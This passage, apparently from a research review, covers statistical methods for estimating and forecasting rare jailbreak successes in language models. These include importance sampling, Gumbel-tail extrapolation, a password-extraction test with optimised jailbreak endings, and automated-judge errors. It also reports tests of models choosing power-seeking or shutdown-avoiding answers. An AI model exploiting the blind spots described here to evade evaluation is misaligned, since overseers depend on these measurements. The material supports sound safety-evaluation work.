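Angell and colleagues sampled from a less safe variant of the target model. A variant that differs more from the target gives harmful responses more often, but its importance weights also vary more. They therefore used a tenth of the StrongREJECT requests to choose, for each target model, the variant they expected to give the lowest variance. They drew 1,000 responses to each request from that variant and compared the estimates with those from 10,000 samples drawn directly from the target.

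Most of the estimates agreed well. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and that 500 are enough to estimate a *p* of around 10^(−4). With 500 plain samples, an evaluator would see no harmful response to such a prompt 95% of the time. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts), each tested on 20 harmless queries. The gain over plain sampling was larger for rarer behaviours.

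The agreement near 10^(−4) is weaker evidence than it seems, because at that level 10,000 plain samples contain about one harmful response, which gives the plain estimate a relative error of 100%. The comparison also leaves out requests for which plain sampling found no harmful responses. At p = 0.0001, this would remove 37% of requests and raise the average plain estimate for the rest to about 0.00016. The comparison therefore supports little more than the order of magnitude.

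Below that level, plain sampling can't confirm the estimates. For one request, importance sampling estimated *p* at five in a trillion on Phi-4 and exactly zero on Qwen2.5-7B. The Phi-4 estimate may be roughly right. The Qwen2.5-7B estimate doesn't show that *p* is zero, because importance sampling returns zero whenever none of the sampled responses is harmful.

### Checking estimates of much rarer events

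Because no benchmark existed, Yang and colleagues chose events whose true probability they could calculate. The simplest is that a particular token appears somewhere in the response. The model computes a probability for every possible token at each step, so even a response without the token shows how likely that token was to appear. Averaging this likelihood over ordinary responses gives an accurate reference value down to 10^(−9). Harmfulness cannot be measured this way because a judge can assess it only after the response is written.

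As in the work of Angell and colleagues, the prompt is fixed and the response is random. The difference is that Yang and colleagues train a new sampling model for each event, which requires the target's weights and a lot of computing. The table shows how many responses it took for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the truth. The events are sets of three words that must appear in a given order in a ten-token response from GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019:

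| Probability of the event | Plain samples needed | Samples needed after training | Plain sampling's computing cost as a multiple of the new method's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0026 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.02 |
| 0.0001 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.4 |
| 0.00003 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 |
| 0.000006 | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6 |
| 0.000001 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 |

The second column applies the 3/N rule in reverse. Taking 3/p samples gives a 95% chance of at least one success, and one success is enough to estimate p to within a factor of ten.

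At a probability of 1 in 10,000, the method needs about 113 times fewer samples than plain sampling but more than twice the computing, because of the training. It uses less computing only for rarer events. For single tokens with probabilities between 10^(−8) and 10^(−7), plain sampling took over 800 times as much computing as the method on average.

It is unclear whether this carries over to jailbreaks. The larger of the two models tested has 2.6 billion parameters, and the longest responses were 50 tokens. Training also relies on a signal that rises as the model gets closer to the event, such as the probability of the chosen token, and it's hard to say what that signal should be for a harmful answer. Yang and colleagues suggest using a step that must happen for the event to occur, such as an AI agent issuing a delete command before it destroys important data. But their method can start without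 any examples of the event. They point out that the method of Angell and colleagues needs some harmful responses for tuning, which are hard to collect when *p* is tiny.

### Random inputs instead of random responses

This line of research began with a slightly different problem, estimating the share of inputs that make a model produce a given token. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied this in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, using greedy decoding, so each input's *p* is 0 or 1.

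They used very small models, with one, two or four layers, and random inputs such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of Python code. To find the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs for each combination of model and input type. They then gave each estimation method the equivalent of 65,536 runs and tested it on tokens with probabilities between 10^(−9) and 10^(−5).

Importance sampling here draws inputs that are more likely to produce the token. Activation extrapolation instead records the numbers inside the model on ordinary inputs and estimates how often they would reach the region that produces the token. One version splits each recording into two uncorrelated parts and pairs every first part with every second part, so *n* inputs yield *n*² artificial recordings. Both methods outperformed plain sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two.

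Wu and Hilton were nevertheless more interested in extrapolation, because importance sampling fails if no search can find an input that produces the rare output. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed to make it practically impossible to find an input that gives a chosen output. We can still estimate the probability of that output by treating the hash's outputs as random.

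Using the same models and inputs, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. The pairing method tended to overestimate, because uncorrelated parts aren't necessarily independent. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities before scoring them, which partly hid the zeros. Those probabilities would be unknown in practice.

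Parulekar and Liu propose another method that works on the model's internal activations. It was less biased than the pairing method, but its errors varied more from token to token. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it did better than the pairing method on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the pairing method did better because it tends to overestimate. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release might reasonably prefer overestimates.

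### What works on closed commercial models

All four methods so far need access to the model's internals, so a company can use them on its own models, but outsiders can't use them on a model they can reach only through a commercial service.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only prompts and responses. They estimate how often a random prompt makes a model run on for a very long time or repeat itself endlessly. Their method breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones:

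1. Send 1,000 random prompts and keep the 100 with the longest responses.
2. Vary those prompts slightly, keeping only changes whose responses are still at least as long as the cut-off, until there are 1,000 prompts again.
3. Repeat until at least a tenth of the current prompts reach the target length.

Each cut contributes a factor of 0.1. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, the cuts fell at 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and 33.5% of the final group reached the 20,000-token target. The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. It took 3,700 prompts, and plain sampling with that many would have found about one such response. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3%, from 1,900 prompts.

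These probabilities apply only to the study's artificial prompts, strings of 40 tokens chosen with the help of a second language model. Changing that second model shifted some estimates by up to a hundredfold, so the estimates don't measure how often real users would see the behaviour. The prompt is the main source of randomness, though the two commercial models also sampled their responses. The average estimates agreed with plain sampling in four comparisons on open models, but Eshra and colleagues make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events.

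This method would be harder to apply to jailbreaks. Response length increases gradually, so the method can rank prompts by how close they come to the target. It can't rank unsuccessful prompts this way if the judge only marks responses as harmful or not. Even a graded judge like StrongREJECT's scores every refusal as 0, so if nearly all of the first 1,000 prompts are refused, nearly all of them get the same score and can't be ranked.

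*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model but regularly shifts effort towards partial responses that look more likely to end in the rare event. The method requires no training, and on safety-related tasks it was more efficient and reliable than plain sampling. To use it on a commercial model, an evaluator would at least need a service that can continue a response from a chosen point.

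| Work | What is random | Access needed | Can outsiders use it on closed models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Input | Gradients or activations | No |
| Parulekar and Liu | Input | Activations | No |
| Angell and colleagues | Response | Weights | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Response | Weights and gradients | No |
| Eshra and colleagues | Input, plus the response for commercial models | Prompts and responses | Yes, given a graded measure of severity |
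| Liu and colleagues | Response | At least the ability to continue partial responses | Possibly, if the service allows it |

For a yes-or-no judgement of harm on a closed model, outside evaluators are mostly left with plain sampling.

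## Forecasting the most dangerous prompts

Suppose an evaluator has measured *p* for 1,000 queries, and the model will receive 100,000 more from the same source. The most dangerous of those 100,000 will almost certainly have a higher *p* than any of the 1,000. Before releasing the model, the evaluator wants to know how much higher.

Running a larger evaluation helps only up to a point. Eshra and colleagues note that OpenAI simulates deployment to estimate how common a behaviour will be, and that the simulation becomes imprecise when the behaviour is rare enough. In February 2025, Jones and colleagues proposed extrapolating from the highest values of *p* in the evaluation, using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random draws.

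### The largest of many draws

Let F(t) be the chance that a single draw is at most t. The largest of *n* independent draws is at most t only if all of them are, which has probability F(t)^n. The largest of *n* queries therefore depends on F around the level that one query in *n* exceeds, but an evaluation of *m* queries gives little information about F above the level that one in *m* exceeds.

Extreme value theory shows that the largest of *n* draws behaves in only a few ways when *n* is large. For an exponential distribution, the chance that a draw exceeds t is e^(−t), so on average one draw in *n* exceeds log n. The chance that the largest of *n* draws is at most log n + x is (1 − e^(−x)/n)^n, which approaches e^(−e^(−x)), the Gumbel distribution, as *n* grows. Multiplying *n* by ten shifts the distribution of the largest draw up by log 10, or about 2.3, without changing its shape.

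Other distributions lead to other limits:

| Limiting family | Upper tail of a single draw | Example | Level that 1 draw in 100 exceeds | Level that 1 draw in 10,000 exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | Thins out roughly exponentially | Exponential | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| Fréchet | Follows a power law | Pareto with exponent 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Weibull | Stops at a finite limit | Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |

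By the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, if we can shift and rescale the largest draw so that its distribution converges to anything other than a single point, the limit must belong to one of these three families. A forecaster therefore needs only the right family and a few numbers, and can ignore the shape of the distribution below the top. But the theorem doesn't determine which family applies to a given model or how many draws it takes to get close to the limit.

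### The Gumbel-tail method

A success probability can't exceed 1, so a straight line drawn through the highest values of *p* would soon reach impossible values. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each *p* to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which has no upper or lower limit:

| *p* | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ψ | −2.63 | −1.93 | −1.53 | −0.83 | 0.37 | 2.25 | 4.60 |

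They assume that the largest score approaches a Gumbel distribution. The forecast follows in five steps:

1. A Gumbel variable with location μ and scale σ exceeds x with probability 1 − e^(−ε), where ε = e^(−(x−μ)/σ).
2. For large x, ε is tiny and 1 − e^(−ε) is almost equal to ε. The logarithm of the probability is then −(x − μ)/σ, which is a straight line in x.
3. Individual scores have the same straight line in their upper tail, even if they don't follow a Gumbel distribution themselves. The chance that the largest of a batch exceeds a high x is roughly the batch size times the chance for one score, so taking logarithms only shifts the line. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then **log S(ψ) ≈ c − sψ** for some constants *c* and *s*.
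4. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n gives the score that one query in *n* exceeds, ψₙ = (log n + c)/s. (The paper's printed version of this step has the wrong sign on the constant.)
5. Converting back to a probability gives **−log pₙ = A·n^(−1/s)**, where A = e^(−c/s).

The result has the same form as the power law for −log(ASR@k), but here *n* is the number of different queries, and the formula describes the worst query rather than the average.

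To find *c* and *s*, Jones and colleagues fit a least-squares line to only the ten highest scores in the evaluation. They treat the *i*-th highest of *m* scores as the level that a share i/(m + 1) of queries exceeds.

They expect a Gumbel limit by analogy with model training. When developers train a language model, the logarithm of its average loss falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the computing used. The loss is itself the negative logarithm of a probability, and searching through more queries for a high *p* resembles running an optimisation for longer. The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't establish that the highest scores follow a straight line.

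There is a firmer argument when some queries have *p* close to 1. For those queries, −log p is nearly 1 − p, so a score above x means 1 − p is below e^(−x). If *p* follows a Beta distribution across queries, the share of queries scoring above x is proportional to e^(−βx), and the line is correct in the limit with s = β. The parameter α sets how slowly ASR@k approaches 100%, and β sets how quickly the worst query approaches certain success.

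For the Beta distribution with α = 0.4 and β = 4, one query in 100 has a *p* above 0.55 and one in 1,000 has one above 0.74. Extending a line through those two points gives 0.93 for the one-in-100,000 level, compared with an exact value of 0.92.

### A worked example

Take an evaluation of 1,000 queries in which the highest *p* is 1% and the tenth-highest is 0.1%. To keep the arithmetic short, draw the line through these two points instead of fitting all ten. The highest score stands for the one-in-1,000 level and the tenth-highest for the one-in-100 level. Between them, −log p falls from 6.91 to 4.61, which is a factor of two-thirds, and the method assumes that every further tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by two-thirds again:

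| One query in | −log *p* | ψ | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4.61 | −1.53 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | −1.12 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | −0.72 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.36 | −0.31 | 26% |

So the worst of 100,000 queries is forecast to work 13% of the time, although no query in the evaluation worked more than 1% of the time. The same line gives a forecast of behaviour frequency, the share of queries with a *p* above some threshold. For a threshold of 50%, the forecast is about one query in 47 million.

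The forecast is sensitive to the highest measurement. If that query's *p* had been 2%, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been 29%, and if it had been 0.5%, it would have been 4%. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity, but the top score still strongly influences the fit because it usually lies furthest from the others.

Even if the line were exactly right, the highest *p* would also vary by chance around the forecast, which is the level that one query in *n* exceeds on average. In the example, the highest *p* among 100,000 queries would fall between 8% and 30% nine times in ten. It would be above the forecast about 63% of the time, which is the chance that at least one of *n* queries exceeds that level.

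### Tests on requests about dangerous substances

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 10 chemical and 9 biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out a particular piece of information. The researchers removed queries that already contained the key word of the answer, since a real attacker wouldn't know it. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models.

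Measuring *p* by repeated sampling for 1.9 million queries would have been too expensive, so they mostly used substitutes for harm that the model's own token probabilities reveal:

- **A fixed sentence.** The probability that the model's output is one particular sentence containing the harmful information. This takes a single pass through the model, but it ignores every other way of giving the same information.
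- **A key word.** The probability of the most informative word in that sentence, given that the model has already produced the words before it. These values are higher, but they correspond to an attacker who can write the start of the model's answer.
- **A key word anywhere.** The share of sampled responses that contain the word. This is the closest to real harm and the only one that requires repeated sampling, though a warning could contain the same word.

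They used the fixed sentence to test forecasts of worst-prompt risk. They drew evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, forecast the highest *p* among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries, and compared the forecast with the measured maximum. The baseline was a log-normal fit, which assumes that −log *p* is log-normal and the scores therefore follow a bell curve. (In Biroli's model, *p* itself is log-normal.) The baseline uses the mean and spread of all the evaluated scores, so ordinary queries determine its tail.

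| Forecast | Mean log error, Gumbel-tail | Mean log error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-prompt risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in powers of ten, so forecasts of worst-prompt risk were off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with 250 for the log-normal. Jones and colleagues report that most forecasts were much closer, with 72% within a factor of ten of the truth. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of 3,000 or more, averaged on a log scale.

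The Gumbel-tail method's mean error fell from 2.0 with 100 evaluation queries to 1.3 with 1,000, while the log-normal method's stayed close to 2.4. With more queries, the ten highest scores lie further into the tail, where a straight line is more likely to fit.

The direction of the errors also matters, because an underestimate gives false reassurance. The Gumbel-tail forecast was too low in 34% of cases and the log-normal forecast in 72%. Jones and colleagues compare these figures with the 50% they would expect from an unbiased method. But even the exact one-in-*n* level would be too low 63% of the time, so the Gumbel-tail method clearly tends to overestimate.

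The forecasts of behaviour frequency used the key word and thresholds from 10% to 90%. A forecast was made only if fewer than one in *m* queries exceeded the threshold, so it always concerned behaviour rarer than the evaluation could normally show. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were typically off by a factor of 6. The log-normal forecasts were off by a factor of about 4,500, because moderately underestimating the highest scores leads to vastly underestimating how often scores exceed a fixed threshold. Averaging the Gumbel-tail forecasts from many random evaluation sets cut their error from 0.8 to 0.4, which means that much of the error came from chance in which queries were chosen.

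Aggregate risk depends on all the queries, so the method draws a *p* for each simulated query, from the extended line if the query falls in the top 1/m and from the evaluated values otherwise. With 1,000 evaluated queries and deployments of up to 500,000 queries, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 20.

These results are better evidence about the shape of the tail than about jailbreaks. A model is so unlikely to produce a fixed sentence that forecast and actual worst-prompt risk differed by less than two percentage points on average. When both probabilities are tiny, even an error by a factor of 50 makes little practical difference.

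### A closer test of harm

Jones and colleagues ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku using the third substitute, whether a key word appears anywhere in the response. They sampled 100 or 500 responses to each of 10,000 queries per substance, and kept only substances for which every query in an initial 100 had a *p* below 50%. They used evaluations of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest *p* among 1,000 to 10,000 queries.

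The forecasts had a mean log error of 0.17, or a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that deployment would be no worse than the evaluation gave an error of 0.47, or a factor of 3. The cases that matter most to a developer are those where the highest *p* was below 50% in the evaluation but above 50% in deployment, and the forecast was above 50% in three quarters of them.

This is much closer to the question an evaluator wants to answer. The forecast is accurate partly because the probabilities are higher, which leaves less room for error on a logarithmic scale. The forecast and the measured maximum also share a bias, since both are based on observed rates, and the highest of thousands of observed rates is likely to be high partly by chance.

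The method also worked when no one was attacking the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about whether it would seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere, under 100,000 system prompts describing ordinary jobs. For individual questions, the method's forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method, but the two did about equally well when questions were combined into groups of ten.

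In a third use, a tester with a fixed budget chose between many queries from a cheap model and fewer from an expensive one. Using the forecasts, the tester picked the source with the higher maximum in 63% of settings, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. Accuracy rose to 79% in settings where the two maxima differed by more than a factor of 100. The forecasts tended to be too high, and more so the further they extrapolated.

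### Using measured harm instead of a fixed sentence

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the chance that a judge marks a response as harmful, in place of the fixed sentence. They randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases from their rewording experiment to an evaluation set and treated the rest as unseen deployment queries.

Their forecast uses the formula for the largest of *n* draws directly. If a share F(τ) of the evaluated queries has a *p* of at most τ, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds τ is

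1 − F(τ)^n

For example, if 1% of evaluated queries have a *p* above 20%, the chance that 100 new queries include at least one such query is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Angell and colleagues found that such predictions matched the deployment set well at different thresholds, although they show the match in a graph and give no error figure. They write in their introduction that the estimates can also predict average harm on unseen queries, but their experiment covers only the worst case.

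The formula takes F from the evaluation set without extrapolating, so it gives a zero chance of exceeding any threshold above the highest evaluated *p*, however large *n* is. But if none of about 2,300 evaluated queries exceeds a threshold, the 95% upper limit on the true share above it is still 0.13%. If the true share were that high, at least one of 5,000 new queries would almost certainly exceed the threshold.

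The test was also easier than a real deployment would be. Paraphrases were split at random, so nearly every request in the deployment set also appeared in the evaluation set with different wording. Keeping all wordings of a request in the same set would test whether the forecast works on new requests.

Angell and colleagues suggest feeding their estimates into the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues, which would extrapolate a direct measure of harm. Parulekar and Liu propose the same use for their estimator of rare outputs.

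### Where the forecast goes wrong

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the most detailed criticism of Gumbel-tail forecasts. It shows mathematically that forecast error comes from noise in the highest scores, curvature in the tail, and rare kinds of query that the evaluation missed.

The noise arises because nobody knows exactly how rare the highest evaluated scores are. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as roughly the one-in-1,000 level, but nine times in ten its true level is between one in 330 and one in 19,500. Once adjusted for the scale of the tail, this noise has the same distribution for every model, so improving the model cannot remove it.

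It also pushes the forecast upwards. On a logarithmic scale, the highest scores are rarer on average than the method assumes, especially the very highest, so the fitted line climbs too steeply. Jones and colleagues also fit rarity as a function of the score and then invert the line, which makes it steeper still. Schwarzer and Niekum calculate that even when the tail is perfectly straight, extrapolating from 1,000 queries to 100,000 gives, on average, the worst score expected from about 460,000 queries. This helps explain why the original forecasts were too low in only 34% of cases, and why the overestimates grew as the forecasts extrapolated further. Assigning slightly different rarity levels to the ten scores removes the bias but not the scatter.

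The straight-line forecast is too high if scores rise more slowly than the line as queries get rarer, as they do when scores follow a bell curve, and too low if they rise faster. The evaluated scores cover only a short range, so their trend may look straight there and still bend further out.

Missing kinds of query always lower the forecast. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses an unusual technique that works very well. An evaluation of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. The straight line then describes only the ordinary queries, and even a perfect fit wouldn't reveal that the others exist. A more flexible curve can correct for curvature, but it can't supply information about queries that aren't in the data.

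Schwarzer and Niekum looked for such failures in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. For prompts marked as toxic, they calculated the probability that a model's response begins with an offensive word. They tested eleven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and the forecast of the highest probability was too low for all of them. In one example with the smallest Qwen3 model, chosen to show a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability in a set of 2,050, and the forecast was about 60 times too low.

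An offensive first word is very different from a successful jailbreak, so the errors may not be the same size for jailbreaks. Their direction is still worrying because it is the opposite of what Jones and colleagues usually found. A plausible reason is that their 100,000 queries for each substance all came from one model following one instruction, while WildChat's prompts came from many people with different aims, who are more like real attackers.

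Forecasting is harder if deployment queries come from a different source than the evaluated ones. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sources can be almost identical by two standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in how dangerous their worst query is. They add a very dangerous kind of query to one source at a rate of two in *n*. This hardly changes the overall mix, but at least one such query will probably appear among *n* queries. Jones and colleagues didn't test any change of source, and they note that real adversaries may adapt to the model.

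### Training the model so that its tail is easier to forecast

If the highest scores depend on the model, a developer can change the model instead of the forecasting method. Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune a model with the forecast error itself as the training target:

1. Take a large set of queries and split it at random into a small evaluation set and a large simulated deployment set.
2. Fit the line to the highest evaluation scores and compare its forecasts with the highest deployment scores.
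3. Adjust the model to reduce the squared error, then split the queries again and repeat.

A model can become more predictable by becoming less safe. In a trial that had no protection against this and used the same split throughout, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore adjusts a query's score only when doing so lowers it. A further penalty discourages changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

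The main test on language models was a password game, in which the system prompt contained a secret word and the user tried to extract it. A prompt's *p* is the probability that the model's next token is the password. Schwarzer and Niekum designed the test to make the original forecast fail. About 0.3% of the prompts had an ending optimised to jailbreak the model, so an evaluation set of 44 usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one.

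On passwords not used in training, the method cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, so the typical error became about eight times smaller. Training the model directly to avoid leaks and correcting the forecasts afterwards without changing the model each cut the squared error by a factor of less than 6. In a second test, where an agent had to cross a grid without stepping on traps, the method cut the squared error by a factor of 14, about as much as ordinary training to do the task better.

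The password result is weaker evidence about forecasting than the factor of 60 makes it seem. Training also lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, and so did direct training against leaks. At that level, a developer has little reason to care whether the forecast is accurate.

A gentler version of the method is more informative. It keeps the scores close to their original values and limits how far training can squeeze them together, because squeezing shrinks the error without straightening the tail. This version cut the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in a harder password game and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts, where the forecast improved for 33 of 40 held-out sets. Cutting the squared error by a factor of 3.2 leaves the typical error at a little more than half its original size. The model's behaviour on ordinary prompts barely changed.

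Training against a score can also teach the model to lower the score without fixing the failure. Here the score covered only the first token of the reply, so the model could have learned to leak the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked this with 8,064 longer replies from a model with 4 billion parameters. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, and in 170 of those only after the first token. The trained model never leaked it. In their first attempt on WildChat, the model stopped giving sensible answers because they applied the penalty protecting ordinary behaviour at the wrong point in the reply.

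The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, and every language-model score depended on a single token. The method also needs a deployment-sized set of scored queries for training, so it saves effort only if the developer makes many later forecasts from small evaluations. More importantly, the held-out sets contained the same kinds of query as the training sets. The method can make known but rare kinds of attack easier to forecast, but there is no evidence that it does so for kinds nobody has thought of.

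A developer may have to keep measuring after release to account for new kinds of attack. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest *p* among the queries users send and updating the forecast as it changes. The data would then include a new kind of attack once someone had used it, and the developer could estimate how much longer deployment would remain low-risk.

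## Judge errors, dependent attempts and the choice of prompts

Every estimate of *p* so far is based on the number of responses that a judge marked as harmful. Even a judge that wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless responses has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 1,000 responses to a prompt that never truly succeeds, and is almost certain to flag at least one of 10,000. So as evaluators make more attempts per prompt to measure the hard-prompt tail, more of the prompts in it will appear to succeed only because of judge errors.

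### How judge errors change the curve

Let *f* be the share of harmless responses that the judge wrongly flags, and *t* the share of harmful responses that it correctly flags. As both Nguyen and colleagues and Chouldechova and colleagues point out, the recorded success probability is then

recorded *p* = t·p + f·(1 − p)

Missed harmful responses are the simpler problem. If the judge has no false positives (*f* = 0), the recorded success probability is t·p, so an attacker seems to need 1/t times as many attempts. With a tail exponent of *b*, this multiplies the measured unbroken share at large *k* by t^(−b) but leaves the exponent unchanged. When b = 0.4, a judge that catches 30% of harmful responses makes that share look about 62% higher than it is.

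False flags change the shape of the curve. If the judge catches every harmful response, the chance that it passes a response is (1 − f)(1 − p). The first factor is the same for every prompt, so it comes out of the average:

**recorded unbroken share = (1 − f)^k × true unbroken share**

This has the same form as the exponential cut-off that Halder and colleagues derived from a minimum *p*. Here is the effect of f = 0.1% on the Beta distribution with α = 0.4 and β = 4:

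| Attempts | True unbroken share | Recorded unbroken share | Recorded local exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26.4% | 23.9% | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 10.6% | 3.9% | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 4.2% | 0.0002% | 10.4 |

The false flags add *fk* to the local exponent. Over a limited range, an evaluator could mistake the rising exponent for evidence that *p* has a log-normal distribution. False flags may explain part of the rise that Biroli found on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. He estimated that one of his judges, Granite Guardian, wrongly flagged about 1 in 10,000 of that model's responses. At 3,000 attempts, this would add 0.3 to the exponent, about a third of the 0.89 he measured, though the exponent would still have risen without the false flags.

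Angell and colleagues also relied on a single automated judge, with 10,000 responses per request. The judge flagged nothing on 82% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B. If its false flags were spread evenly over requests, *f* can't have been much above 1 in 50,000 for that model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the judge flagged at least one response on 74% of requests. Mistakes alone could produce that result only if the judge made them about seven times as often on Llama's responses as on Olmo's.

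### What human audits found

Biroli labelled 500 responses from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model by hand, without seeing the judges' verdicts. He counted a response as harmful if it gave any of the requested content, even in partial or degraded form, and set aside 37 unclear cases. After weighting the sample to match the full run of 4 million responses, he estimated that 14% of the responses Granite flagged were harmful, compared with 79% of those the HarmBench classifier flagged.

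The table shows how much the results for this model depend on the judge. The median *p* comes from Biroli's log-normal fits, and the last column counts how many of the 400 requests had no recorded success in 10,000 attempts:

| Judge | Responses flagged | Flags that were on harmful responses | Median *p* | Requests never broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 4.4% | 14% | 4.6% | 0 |
| HarmBench | 0.3% | 79% | 0.15% | 5 |
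| Both must agree | 0.12% | 88% | 0.05% | 39 |

Granite counted at least 90 successes for every request. But when Biroli checked 97 of its flags on the 20 hardest requests, all on responses the other judge had passed, he found only 2 harmful responses. Granite flagged about 1.4% of all responses to those requests, well above the 0.3% false-flag rate that Biroli estimated when he assumed the rate was the same for every request. Subtracting an average false-flag rate therefore wouldn't give accurate success rates for the hardest requests.

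The misses may be an even larger problem. Of 96 responses that both judges passed, three were harmful. At that rate, the full run would contain about 120,000 harmful responses that neither judge caught, compared with about 29,000 that at least one caught. Three responses are too few for a precise estimate, but even the lower end of the 95% interval gives about 40,000. Granite's overall rate of 4.4% might then be close to the true rate because its false flags and misses roughly cancel out overall, though they don't for individual requests.

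Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, compared four judges with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. The sample included only responses that another automated judge had already flagged, which leaves out most of the easy refusals, so the result doesn't show that judges are near chance on ordinary responses. But flagged responses are the ones that matter in an evaluation with thousands of attempts per prompt. Schwinn and colleagues found that false positives especially inflated the measured success of the random-perturbation attack of Hughes and colleagues, which makes up to 10,000 tries per request.

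The wording of the judge's instructions also affects how many responses it rates as harmful. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of the instructions for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, all with the same definition of harm. The judge used each version to grade the same responses, which six models had given to 400 HarmBench requests. For DeepSeek V3, the share of responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Rewording the instructions moved this share by 20 percentage points even when their structure and the judge's role stayed the same.

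The effect was much smaller for some models, with a range of 2 points for GPT-4.1. Much of the variation came from copyright requests, where the harmful share moved by 40 points, compared with at most 5.4 points in any other category. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment doesn't show which wording is most accurate.

### What a second verdict repairs

Real judges tend to make mistakes on the same responses. If their mistakes were independent, two judges that each wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless responses would both flag only one harmless response in a million. In Biroli's audit, 12 of the 96 responses that both judges flagged were harmless. Scaling this up implies that the two judges wrongly agreed on about 1.6 harmless responses in 10,000, roughly seven times as many as independent mistakes would produce. If these errors were spread evenly over requests, an unbreakable request would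 have about an 80% chance of looking broken after 10,000 attempts.

Requiring both judges to agree also discards real successes. They agreed on only about 15% of the harmful responses that at least one of them flagged.

Asking the same judge again can reduce random errors, but not consistent ones, such as always mistaking a particular harmless response for a harmful one. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested four attacks on five open models and counted a success only if the judge rated the response harmful ten times in a row. This lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict. With the judge's temperature at 0, ten verdicts gave the same result as one.

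The lower rate may not be more accurate either. If a judge correctly flags a harmful response 90% of the time, the chance that ten verdicts are all correct is 35%. A majority vote would remove much of the randomness without this downward bias. Setting the judge's temperature to 0 takes less compute, but it makes the verdicts repeatable without making them more accurate.

Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of one. This works when false flags are rarer than real successes. Suppose *f* is 0.1% and the evaluator makes 1,000 attempts. An unbreakable request has only a 0.4% chance of getting five or more flags, while a request with p = 0.01 will nearly always get that many. But a request with p = 0.001 usually won't, so this method removes part of the tail the evaluator wants to measure.

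When *p* is very small, the best check is for a person to read the flagged responses. With 400 requests, 1,000 attempts each and a false-flag rate of 0.1%, that person would read about 400 false flags along with the real successes. To find misses, someone also has to read a random sample of the responses that the judge did not flag.

Validating the judge in advance is harder because false flags are rare. To show with 95% confidence that *f* is below 1 in 10,000, an evaluator needs about 30,000 harmless responses with no false flags. That is more than four times as many labels as Schwinn and colleagues collected.

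### When attempts depend on each other

The forecasts also assume that *p* stays the same from one attempt to the next. An attacker who learns from refusals can raise it, while a provider can ban the attacker or fix the weakness. The table shows how much this could matter for an easy prompt and a hard one over 1,000 attempts:

| What changes | *p* starts at 0.1 | *p* starts at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
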